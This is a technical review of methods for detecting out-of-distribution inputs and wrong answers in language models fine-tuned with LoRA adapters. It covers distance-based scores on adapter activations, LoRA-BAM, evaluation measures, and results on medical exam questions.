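# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and failures in fine-tuned language models with adapter modules

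## Adapters, unfamiliar inputs and model errors

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece (a token) at a time, after training on a very large and general body of writing. Developers often fine-tune such a model for a narrower task by training it further on examples of that task. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so many developers leave the original weights frozen and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The fine-tuned model usually does well on inputs that resemble its fine-tuning examples, but it also answers all other inputs in the same form and often with the same apparent confidence. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to flag inputs unlike the training data, which they call out-of-distribution (OOD), and answers that are probably wrong. Adapters can help with both because their internal outputs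 reflect the fine-tuning task, and a developer can also train a separate adapter to do the flagging.

In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a general model with about seven billion weights, on the training questions of MedMCQA. This dataset contains about 194,000 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The fine-tuned model replies with a single token, its choice of option.

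Suppose this model receives three more four-option questions and returns one letter for each. The first, a law question far from the training data, is whether a spoken promise to sell land binds the seller. The second, a nutrition question close to the training data, is how much fibre an adult should eat in a day. The third, an ordinary exam question of the kind the model trained on, is which nerve a fracture in the middle of the upper arm bone most often injures. The model picks the ulnar nerve, but the right answer is the radial nerve.

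### How LoRA works

The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a vector x, by a matrix of weights W, and full fine-tuning changes W itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept W fixed and added a second path beside it, so that the layer's output h becomes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

A is a short, wide matrix that compresses x into a few numbers, Ax. B is a tall, narrow matrix that expands Ax to the size of the layer's output. The number of entries in Ax is the rank, r. For example, if the rank is 1, x = (3, 1, 2) and A is the single row (1, 0, 0.5), then Ax = 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. If B is the column (0.1, 0, −0.2), the adapter adds (0.4, 0, −0.8) to Wx.

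Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change in weights which a new task requires has low rank, so that squeezing it through a few numbers costs little. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. BAx is then zero, and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until training changes A and B. (A constant, α/r, also multiplies the adapter's contribution. Tuning it has much the same effect as tuning the learning rate, and the formula above leaves it out.)

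According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models (2023)*, a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs has n_in × n_out weights, and its LoRA pair, A and B, has r(n_in + n_out), where r is the rank. Llama2-7B represents each token as 4,096 numbers, and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the number in the frozen matrix.

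Transformer language models have several weight matrices in every layer. Four of them (query, key, value and output) belong to attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. LoRA can in principle be applied to any weight matrix, but Hu and colleagues studied it only on the attention matrices. Salimbeni and colleagues attached rank-16 LoRA modules to the query and value matrices in all 32 layers of Llama2-7B. This gives 64 pairs of LoRA matrices with about 8.4 million trained weights in total, roughly one for every 800 weights in the model.

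After training, the developer can multiply B by A, which gives a matrix of the same shape as W, and replace W with W + BA. The merged layer does a single multiplication, so the adapter adds no delay. The word "adapter" originally meant a different design, which adds extra layers that every token must pass through in sequence. When Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on single short inputs, two versions of that design raised the time for one pass from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9 and 25.8. The developer can undo a merge by subtracting BA, then add another product to switch tasks. In ordinary use, merging makes it hard to process inputs that need different adapters in the same batch.

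Another drawback of merging is that some detectors need Ax, which a merged layer never computes separately. Salimbeni and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the LoRA weights separate at deployment, though they concede that model-serving platforms do not normally pass the values of Ax on to users. Keeping the adapter separate also lets an operator compare the model's outputs with and without it, or run a task adapter and a detector adapter on one copy of the frozen weights.

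### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the data used to fit the model or the detector. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD).

One way to divide unfamiliar inputs is by their distance from the training data. Salimbeni and colleagues drew theirs from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They counted anatomy, clinical knowledge, medical genetics and college biology among the near-OOD subjects, and professional law, astronomy and abstract algebra among the far-OOD ones. They also put college chemistry on the far list, so the line is partly a matter of judgement. Nutrition is on neither list, but it is related to medicine and fits the description of near-OOD.

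The other division is between covariate and semantic shifts. In a covariate shift, the form of the input changes but the task stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), stays the same. An example would be the nerve question retold in a patient's words, with spelling mistakes. In a semantic shift, the input is of a new kind. *TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025), a work on image classifiers, defines this as an input whose true class is not among those the classifier learned, such as a deer shown to a classifier that has learned only vehicles.

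Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate both divisions with a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. A picture of a meerkat is near-OOD and one of a house number is far-OOD. They object to the word "near" because an ape of an unfamiliar breed is even closer to the training data, and because such label-preserving shifts may matter more in practice than the new classes that researchers usually use to test OOD detectors.

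The definition of semantic shift used for images does not fully fit language models. A classifier that sorts images into apes and bears has no right answer for a meerkat, but the law question has a right answer among its four options. The medical model may well pick it, because its frozen weights come from general training. For text, a semantic shift is better understood as a new kind of question, so whoever deploys the model has to decide which kinds are new. A hospital, for example, might count nutrition questions as part of the model's job.

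Yang and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which the relation between input and correct answer changes. For example, a model trained before 2023 may still name Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's team, although the correct answer is now Inter Miami. A detector that examines only the input cannot detect this shift because the question is the same as before.

A model can be unsure because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), which more data can reduce, or because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty), which more data cannot reduce. Yang and colleagues give a fair coin toss as the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no further training would improve on a forecast of 50%. In the medical example, the law question raises epistemic uncertainty, while an exam question worded so badly that two options are defensible raises aleatoric uncertainty. Salimbeni and colleagues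 estimate epistemic uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training data, and aleatoric uncertainty from the entropy of the answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several options. Entropy is only a rough measure of aleatoric uncertainty, because a model can also spread its probability when it lacks knowledge.

### Three detection tasks

OOD detection classifies inputs by where they come from, regardless of whether the model's answer is correct. A perfect OOD detector would flag the law question but not the nerve question, which is answered wrongly but is not an unusual input. Wrong-answer detection, called misclassification detection in the literature on classifiers, separates correct from incorrect answers within the kinds of input that the training data covered, so it would flag the answer to the nerve question but does not apply to the law question.

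Zhu and Zhang define a combined task, failure detection, which their method approaches by merging LoRA modules trained for different kinds of failure. The ideal rejection rule is

$$r(x)=\begin{cases}1, & x\in[P_{\text{in}}\cup P_{\text{cov}}]\,(y\neq h(x))\ \cup\ P_{\text{sem}}\\[2pt] 0, & x\in[P_{\text{in}}\cup P_{\text{cov}}]\,(y=h(x))\end{cases}$$

P_in is the source of the training data, P_cov and P_sem are the sources under covariate and semantic shift, h(x) is the model's answer, and y is the correct answer. A value of 1 means "reject". The rule rejects every input of a new kind and every wrong answer to a familiar kind of input, whatever the input's form, and accepts the rest. It is an ideal because it uses y, which no detector has when the model answers.

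| Input and answer | OOD detection | Wrong-answer detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question, right answer | accept | accept | accept |
| Exam question, wrong answer | accept | flag | flag |
| Medical question in a patient's words, right answer | accept | accept | accept |
| Medical question in a patient's words, wrong answer | accept | flag | flag |
| Law question, any answer | flag | outside its scope | flag |

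The patient's question is OOD in the broad sense because it comes from a different source, but the table follows Zhu and Zhang, who use the term "OOD detection" only for semantic shift. A detector that measures distance from the training data may still flag the question. In failure detection, that flag is an error if the model's answer is correct.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that much of the OOD literature evaluates detectors against the wrong target. Most papers on OOD detection for classifiers say their main purpose is to detect the classifier's errors, but they score their methods on an "outlier label", which records only whether an input came from another dataset. A detector therefore scores well for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. When Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from separate research traditions on the same range of failures, the best overall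 was a simple baseline, the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen class. Their evidence comes from images, but the argument applies to any model with a defined task.

Papers disagree about whether a detector should reject the law question when the model happens to answer it correctly. Under the rule in *TrustLoRA*, it should. Salimbeni and colleagues count a correct answer as a success when they test wrong-answer detection on law and other far-OOD subjects. Rejection suits an operator who has no grounds to trust the model outside medicine, but it discards some correct answers.

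### The measures

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator flags every case that scores above a chosen threshold. Six answers from the medical model, with invented scores from a wrong-answer detector, show how the common measures work.

| Question | Detector's score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.70 | right |
| 3 | 0.60 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.40 | right |
| 5 | 0.30 | right |
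| 6 | 0.10 | right |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags questions 1, 2 and 3. Recall is the share of bad cases it flags, here two out of two, or 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases it flags, here one out of four, or 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but halves recall.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two wrong and four right answers make eight pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer to question 1 scores higher than all four right answers, and the wrong answer to question 3 scores higher than three of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

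AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad cases are. Suppose the model gave 400 right answers for every two wrong ones, and the detector kept its recall of 100% and its false alarm rate of 25%. It would raise 100 false alarms for two real errors, yet the AUROC would still be 0.875. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are really bad, would fall from 67% to about 2%. For this reason, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of bad cases.

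Jaeger and colleagues raise a different objection to AUROC. Some detection methods change the model, and a method that makes the model worse may add errors that are easy to spot. If question 4 became a wrong answer with a score of 0.95, the model would get only three questions right, but the AUROC would rise to 8/9, or 0.889.

They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead, where lower is better. Coverage is the share of answers that the operator keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. If the operator adds the six original answers one at a time, from the most trusted (question 6) to the least trusted (question 1), the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3. Their average, 0.131, approximates the AURC. With question 4 spoiled, it rises to 0.247, so AURC does reflect the damage. Zhu and Zhang report AURC in thousandths, so they would write 0.131 as 131.

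Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers with similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If confidence is 90% on ten answers and seven are correct, the gap is 0.2. If confidence is 60% on ten others and six are correct, the gap is zero, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.1. Good calibration does not guarantee good detection. A model with 70% confidence in every answer and 70% accuracy has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

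The meaning of "false positive rate" varies between papers because they differ on which class they call positive. Many report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. Hendrycks and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks (2017)* calls in-distribution inputs positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as in-distribution. The adapter paper *LoRA-Ensemble (2024)* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration (2026)* follow this second usage.

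The meaning of an FPR95 of 20% depends on which class is treated as positive. Suppose a detector is meant to flag law questions, and is tested on 1,000 medical and 1,000 law questions. If law is the positive class, it catches 950 law questions and wrongly flags 200 medical ones. If medicine is the positive class, it wrongly flags 50 medical questions and misses 200 law questions. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects (2023)* criticizes papers for switching between the two conventions without saying so, and reports both for the same image detector. With pictures of textures as the OOD set, FPR95 was 46.3% when in-distribution images were positive and 66.9% when OOD images were positive. With pictures of house numbers, the first figure was higher, at 24.9% versus 19.2%, so no fixed correction converts one into the other.

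## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data in the adapter's activations

A developer who has fine-tuned a model with LoRA already has most of the parts of an OOD detector. Salimbeni and colleagues built one from the task adapter of their medical model without further training. They collected the small vectors Ax that the adapter computes for the training questions, found where those vectors usually lie, and scored each new question by its distance from that region. This score depends only on the input, and it separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing.

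### From a question to a LoRA embedding

Each of the medical model's 64 LoRA modules turns a token into 16 numbers, the entries of Ax. Salimbeni and colleagues join these short vectors end to end and then average over all the tokens in the question. The result is the LoRA embedding, a single vector whose length does not depend on the length of the question:

$$E_{\text{LoRA}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[A_1x_{1,t}\,;\;A_2x_{2,t}\,;\;\dots\,;\;A_{64}x_{64,t}\big]$$

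Here N is the number of tokens, x with subscripts j and t is the input to module j at token t, and the semicolons join vectors. For example, a question might have two tokens and the model two modules of rank 2. If the modules give (1, 3) and (0, 2) for the first token, and (3, 1) and (2, 4) for the second, the joined vectors are (1, 3, 0, 2) and (3, 1, 2, 4), and the embedding is their average, (2, 2, 1, 3).

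The medical model has two modules of rank 16 in each of 32 layers, so its embedding should have 32 × 2 × 16 = 1,024 entries, but Salimbeni and colleagues give 2,048. They may have miscalculated, or they may have misdescribed the set-up, since a rank of 32 or modules on four matrices per layer would give 2,048.

For comparison, they averaged the activations of the model's last layer in the same way, which gives 4,096 numbers per question. They joined vectors from several layers only for LoRA, because its vectors are short. Joining the full activations of all 32 layers would give 131,072 numbers per question.

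### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest way to score a new embedding is its ordinary distance from the average training embedding. This ignores the fact that training data vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for that. The developer computes the mean μ of the training embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of every entry and how the entries vary together. The score of a new embedding z is

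$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

Strictly this is the squared distance, but leaving out the square root does not change which inputs score higher.

Suppose an embedding has two entries, both with mean 0, and the training data have a variance of 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1 for (2, 0), which is typical of the training data, and 2²/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2). The covariance matrix also accounts for correlations between entries. If both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the squared distance is about 1.1 for (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1), because the training data rarely have one entry high and the other low.

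Researchers used this distance on neural networks well before LoRA. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fits a separate mean for each class, computes one score per layer and combines the layers' scores with weights from a logistic regression. Salimbeni and colleagues fit a single mean and covariance to the whole training set and join the layers' activations before measuring the distance, so they don't need class labels or a second model to weight the layers.

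In high dimensions, Mahalanobis distance is not very sensitive to an input that is unusual in only one direction. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the squared distance of a training example averages the number of dimensions. For a LoRA embedding with 1,024 dimensions, the average is 1,024 and the standard deviation is about 45. A question that lies five standard deviations from the mean in one direction, but is typical in the others, scores only about 24 above average. This is roughly half a standard deviation of the score, so the detector is likely to miss the question.

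### Relative distance and nearest neighbours

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this weakness in an image classifier. They split the distance into a sum over independent directions,

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\sum_{d}\frac{l_d^{2}}{\lambda_d}$$

where l_d is the input's displacement along direction d and λ_d is the variance of the training data along it. The classifier had learned the 100 kinds of object in the CIFAR-100 image set, and the unfamiliar pictures came from the related set CIFAR-10. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the unfamiliar pictures lay clearly farther out. In all the remaining directions the two sets had much the same distances, and there were so many of these directions that they swamped the useful ones.

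Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance that measures how unusual the input is in general:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=\mathrm{MD}_{\text{train}}(z)-\mathrm{MD}_{\text{background}}(z)$$

In the 2021 version, the background is a Gaussian fitted to all training classes together, and the foreground is the nearest single class. AUROC on the image task rose from about 0.75 to 0.81. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to models that write text, where there are no classes. They fitted the foreground to the fine-tuning data and the background to a broad collection of web pages. For a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles, plain distance detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.651, while relative distance achieved 0.828.

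For example, suppose the training embeddings have mean (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in both entries, and the background has mean (4, 0) and variances of 4 and 1. A law question at (3, 0.5) and an oddly formatted medical question at (0.5, 3) both have a plain squared distance of 9.25. The law question is typical of the background, with a background distance of only 0.5, so subtracting that distance leaves a relative score of 8.75. The medical question is unusual for both the training data and the background. Its background distance is 12.06, so its relative score is −2.81, which counts as in-distribution.

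This method requires a background dataset, and the result depends on choosing it well. Salimbeni and colleagues used PubMedQA, a set of questions about the abstracts of biomedical papers. It is much narrower than web text and close to the subject of the fine-tuning data.

Nearest-neighbour scoring also drops the assumption that the training data cluster around a single mean. If half of the training questions have an entry near 0 and the other half near 10, the mean is 5, so an input at 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no training question lies near it. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to length 1 and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest training example. They set the threshold using only in-distribution data, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of them.

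On a standard set of small images, their nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted an average of 29% of OOD images at that threshold, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Results varied widely, however, and Mahalanobis distance did better on photographs of house numbers, wrongly accepting only 9% against 28%. The nearest-neighbour method needs the stored training embeddings at run time and a choice of k, which Salimbeni and colleagues set to 100.

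### The test on medical exam questions

Salimbeni and colleagues compared these scores and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, on their fine-tuned Llama2-7B. The in-distribution inputs were MedMCQA questions kept out of training, and the OOD inputs were questions from MMLU subjects. The numbers are AUROCs, and the three subjects on the left are near-OOD.

| Score | Anatomy | College biology | Clinical knowledge | Law | Computer science |
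|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.312 | 0.774 | 0.428 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Mahalanobis, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.890 | 0.814 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.688 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, LoRA | 0.762 | 0.998 | 0.828 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Nearest neighbour, last layer | 0.296 | 0.786 | 0.387 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Nearest neighbour, LoRA | 0.729 | 0.890 | 0.819 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
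| Perplexity | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.712 | 0.587 |

Every distance score detects law and computer science as OOD almost perfectly, whichever embedding it uses. On the near-OOD subjects, LoRA embeddings make plain Mahalanobis distance usable, raising its performance from 0.428 to 0.814 on clinical knowledge and from 0.312 to 0.733 on anatomy.

The gain is smaller compared with the best existing method, relative Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. Plain Mahalanobis distance on LoRA embeddings clearly beats it on clinical knowledge, matches it on anatomy (0.733 against 0.730) and loses on college biology (0.890 against 0.998). Both methods average 0.81 over these three subjects, but plain Mahalanobis distance on LoRA embeddings doesn't need a background dataset. Combining a background dataset with LoRA embeddings gives the best result in the table, an average of 0.86. Salimbeni and colleagues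 give no error bars, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

### When the ranking runs backwards

Several AUROCs for the last layer are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The detector should place anatomy questions farther from the training data than the MedMCQA exam questions it is supposed to accept. An AUROC of 0.312 on anatomy means that it does this in only 31% of pairs of one anatomy question and one MedMCQA question.

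Reversing the score would raise 0.312 to 0.688, but it would also lower the 0.999 on law to 0.001. An operator would need labelled examples of each kind of unfamiliar input to know when to reverse it, and distance-based detectors are attractive mainly because they don't need such examples.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, examined how such reversals arise. The average squared distance of a group of inputs from the training mean has two parts, the distance of the group's own centre and the spread of the group around that centre:

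$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MD}(z)]=(\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

Here ν is the centre of the group, C is its covariance, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In one dimension, with a training mean of 0 and a variance of 1, familiar inputs have an average squared distance of 0² + 1 = 1. A group of unfamiliar inputs centred on 0.5 with a variance of 0.25 has a smaller average, 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5, even though its centre is farther from the training mean.

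Saghir found this pattern in real data, using features that summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. In a set of hateful and ordinary tweets, the hateful ones had a more distant centre and a tighter spread. Distance from the ordinary tweets gave an AUROC of 0.444, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. When Saghir widened the hateful group to match the spread of the ordinary tweets, the AUROC of the distance score rose to 0.545. The same adjustment made spam detection worse, so unequal spread can also help detection.

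Saghir did not test LoRA embeddings or medical questions, but the explanation would fit them. MedMCQA covers 21 subjects and about 2,400 topics, so the MMLU anatomy questions, which cover one subject, could easily form a tight group inside the broad region the training questions occupy.

Shared vocabulary is another possible cause. Ren and colleagues tested a translation model on legal texts, and relative Mahalanobis distance on the inputs gave an AUROC of 0.389. The legal test set had 48.8% of its single words in common with the training data, the largest share of any of their test sets, and they suggest this as a reason for the low score.

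Differences in length can cause the opposite error by inflating a detector's score. One of the detectors that Saghir adapted scored 0.919 on spam, but only 0.530 when the spam and ordinary messages were of similar length. Not every detector depended on length in this way, and some scored higher with the matched messages. Salimbeni and colleagues did not match their questions by length. Law exam questions often describe a whole dispute, so part of the near-perfect score on law could come from length. This is one of several doubts about using MMLU subjects as OOD data.

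### What the adapter contributes

Salimbeni and colleagues attribute the improvement to LoRA, but the two embeddings they compared also differ in other ways. The LoRA embedding draws on every layer of the model, while the other draws only on the last. The LoRA embedding is also a quarter of the size, so it has fewer uninformative directions to obscure the useful ones. Either difference might explain the improvement, even if the adapter's training contributed nothing.

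In theory, Ax should be especially useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *LoRAtorio* (2025), a paper on image generation, points out that an adapter responds only to the part of its input that lies in the row space of A, which spans only a few directions. An input orthogonal to all of them gives Ax = 0, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output. If training aligned these directions with the fine-tuning task, unfamiliar inputs would tend to produce small values of Ax, and a distance score could detect them as long as the training inputs produced larger ones.

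Evidence about how LoRA learns weakens this argument. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on several tasks and compared the trained matrices. The trained A matrices were similar when runs started from the same random A, even on different tasks, and dissimilar when runs started from different random values, even on the same task. The trained B matrices were similar across runs on the same task and different across tasks. Zhu and colleagues also argue that a random, untrained A should work nearly as well as a trained one.

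If that holds for the medical model, Ax is close to a random compression of each layer's input. It would still reflect the fine-tuning somewhat, because the B matrices in earlier layers change the input to later layers. Consistent with this, Salimbeni and colleagues found that LoRA embeddings shift as fine-tuning continues. But ordinary activations in later layers also reflect these changes.

Fine-tuning itself can greatly improve OOD detection. In their 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues tested plain Mahalanobis distance on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which the assistant does not support. The AUROC was 0.755 with pretrained BERT and 0.979 after fine-tuning on the supported requests, at which point relative distance no longer had an advantage. They suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Yang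 and colleagues also cite work on language models in which fine-tuning on in-distribution data improved OOD detection. However, the last-layer activations that scored 0.312 on anatomy also came from a fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain the difference between the two embeddings.

Salimbeni and colleagues did not run two controls that would settle the matter: replacing each trained A with a random matrix of the same size when computing the embedding, and compressing the ordinary activations of all the layers to 1,024 numbers. If the random matrices worked as well, a developer who had already merged the adapter could compute an equally good embedding from the merged model's activations, which would remove one reason for keeping the LoRA weights separate.

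### LoRA-BAM: boxes and paraphrases

*LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also measures Ax but changes the shape of the region that counts as familiar. The points within a given Mahalanobis distance of the mean form an ellipsoid. If the training questions fall into separate groups, an ellipsoid that covers them also includes the empty space between them. *LoRA-BAM* covers the groups with separate boxes instead.

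The detector first sorts the training embeddings into clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of several centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. For each cluster, the smallest and largest values in every dimension define a box, which the detector widens in each dimension by Δ times the cluster's standard deviation in that dimension. It flags a question if the question's embedding lies outside every box.

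For example, a cluster of four training questions might have the two-dimensional embeddings (3.6, 2.1), (4.8, 1.3), (5.2, 2.7) and (6.4, 1.9). The tight box runs from 3.6 to 6.4 in the first dimension and from 1.3 to 2.7 in the second. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so Δ = 0.4 moves the limits out to 3.2 and 6.8 in the first dimension and to 1.1 and 2.9 in the second. A paraphrase of one of the questions, at (6.6, 2.0), is outside the tight box but inside the wider one, so the detector accepts it with the wider box. A nutrition question at (5.0, 3.1) is outside both boxes, so the detector flags it. With Δ = 1, the upper limit in the second dimension rises to 3.2, and the detector accepts the nutrition question too.

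The check takes little compute because it only compares each number with two limits, and an operator can see which dimension triggered a flag. But a box ignores correlations, so it would treat the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the earlier example alike. Inputs are also more likely to fall outside the box as the number of dimensions grows, because a single out-of-range entry is enough to trigger a flag. If each entry of a 32-dimensional embedding independently had a 0.5% chance of leaving its range, about 15% of familiar questions would be flagged.

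Paraphrases are a particular problem. A nurse who rephrases the nerve question should still get an answer, but the new wording may move the embedding just outside the box. Wu and colleagues addressed this during fine-tuning. They had another language model paraphrase the training questions and added a second term to the training loss that penalizes the distance between the LoRA features of a question and those of its paraphrase. Unlike a Mahalanobis detector, the full method therefore cannot simply be added to an already trained adapter.

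They tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA and the same kind of medical and MMLU questions. The table gives the percentage of questions each detector flagged after training with the paraphrase loss. Each detector uses the threshold at which it accepts 95% of in-distribution calibration questions. Cosine similarity compares the direction of an embedding with that of the training mean.

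| Detector | Medical, paraphrased | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-BAM | 3 | 55 | 58 | 91 | 95 | 84 |
| Mahalanobis | 7 | 25 | 49 | 35 | 96 | 77 |
| Cosine similarity | 9 | 17 | 41 | 26 | 97 | 81 |

Flags in the first column are false alarms, and flags in the other columns are correct. LoRA-BAM catches more than twice as many anatomy and nutrition questions as Mahalanobis distance does. Each OOD set has 100 questions, so a figure such as 55% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Sampling noise could explain the gaps of nine points on biology and seven on computer science, but the gaps on anatomy and nutrition are far too large for that.

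The difference in false alarms on paraphrases, 3% against 7% and 9%, is harder to judge because Wu and colleagues do not say how many paraphrases they tested. If there were 100, a difference between three and seven flags could easily be due to chance. A language model also wrote the paraphrases, so they may be tidier than what a worried patient would type.

Without the paraphrase loss, most of the boxes' advantage disappears. Wu and colleagues give no figures at 95% acceptance for that case, but at Δ = 1 the boxes flagged 9% of paraphrased medical questions, 22% of anatomy questions, 39% of nutrition questions and 55% of law questions. Mahalanobis distance on the same model flagged 6%, 24%, 35% and 81%, respectively. Tighter boxes caught more unfamiliar questions but also wrongly flagged many more medical paraphrases. At Δ = 0.2, they flagged 95% of nutrition questions and 64% of medical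 paraphrases.

So the training matters more than the boxes. Results from Salimbeni and colleagues support this. Nearest-neighbour scoring can follow separate groups, as boxes can, but on their LoRA embeddings it did no better than a single ellipsoid (0.819 against 0.814 on clinical knowledge, 0.729 against 0.733 on anatomy). The loss did not help every detector, though. Mahalanobis distance flagged about as many anatomy and nutrition questions with it as without it, and the share of computer science questions flagged fell from 97% to 77%.

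It is less clear why combining the loss with the boxes works. Wu and colleagues reason that the boxes need less widening if paraphrases stay close to the originals. Yet boxes at Δ = 1 flagged 40% of the medical paraphrases with the loss, and only 9% without it. To reduce the 40% to 3%, Wu and colleagues must have widened the boxes by considerably more than one standard deviation. The loss may have shrunk the clusters so much that even several standard deviations are a short distance, but they report no cluster sizes that would show this.

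Wu and colleagues acknowledge using one small model and few random seeds, so the five-point standard error doesn't include the variation between training runs. They say in the text that the training data was MedMCQA, but their results table lists MedQA, a different set of medical exam questions, and describes it as 100 question-answer pairs. They also say they took features from "the LoRA-modified projection layer", which suggests a single layer and a much shorter embedding than the one joined from 64 modules.

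Even so, the Mahalanobis figures from Wu and colleagues are the closest thing to an independent check on Salimbeni and colleagues, and the two sets of results agree surprisingly well. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar questions both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.733 would correspond to catching 22% of anatomy questions at a 5% false alarm rate, and 0.890 to catching 54% of biology questions. Wu and colleagues measured about 25% and 50% on a different and much smaller model. An AUROC above 0.7 can therefore be of little practical use, since at that false alarm rate the detector would miss about three-quarters of anatomy questions.

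### The same distances without an adapter

Later work has mostly used the model's own activations. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies Mahalanobis distance to a guard model, a separate classifier that scores how unsafe a conversation is. It averages the second-to-last layer's activations over the tokens, keeps one mean for safe training inputs and another for unsafe ones, and flags any input far from both.

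Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, computed plain Mahalanobis distance on averaged activations from frozen Qwen3 models, with no fine-tuning. On CLINC150, a set of assistant requests, the AUROC was 0.856 with 0.6 billion weights, 0.867 with 1.7 billion and 0.903 with 4 billion. The older BERT model, also frozen, reached 0.791. Size did not help on a second benchmark built from film reviews, where BERT scored 0.965 and the largest Qwen3 model 0.951. The CLINC150 results suggest that a developer with a recent model should try ordinary activations before keeping the adapter separate. Barkley and colleagues did not test LoRA embeddings, so their results do not show that these are useless, and the MedMCQA comparison has not been run on models of this generation.

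*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Mahalanobis distance on the last-layer activations of a frozen Llama2-7B with no adapter, the same model that Salimbeni and colleagues had fine-tuned. The distance separated film reviews from translation data with an AUROC of 0.999, but it did much worse when the familiar and unfamiliar inputs were different requests of a similar kind. It scored 0.80 and 0.86 on two such splits of CLINC150, and 0.67 on a set of bank customers' questions with 38 kinds of request inside the service and 39 outside it. Catching 95% of the outside requests in the bank set would have meant rejecting 83% of the valid ones.

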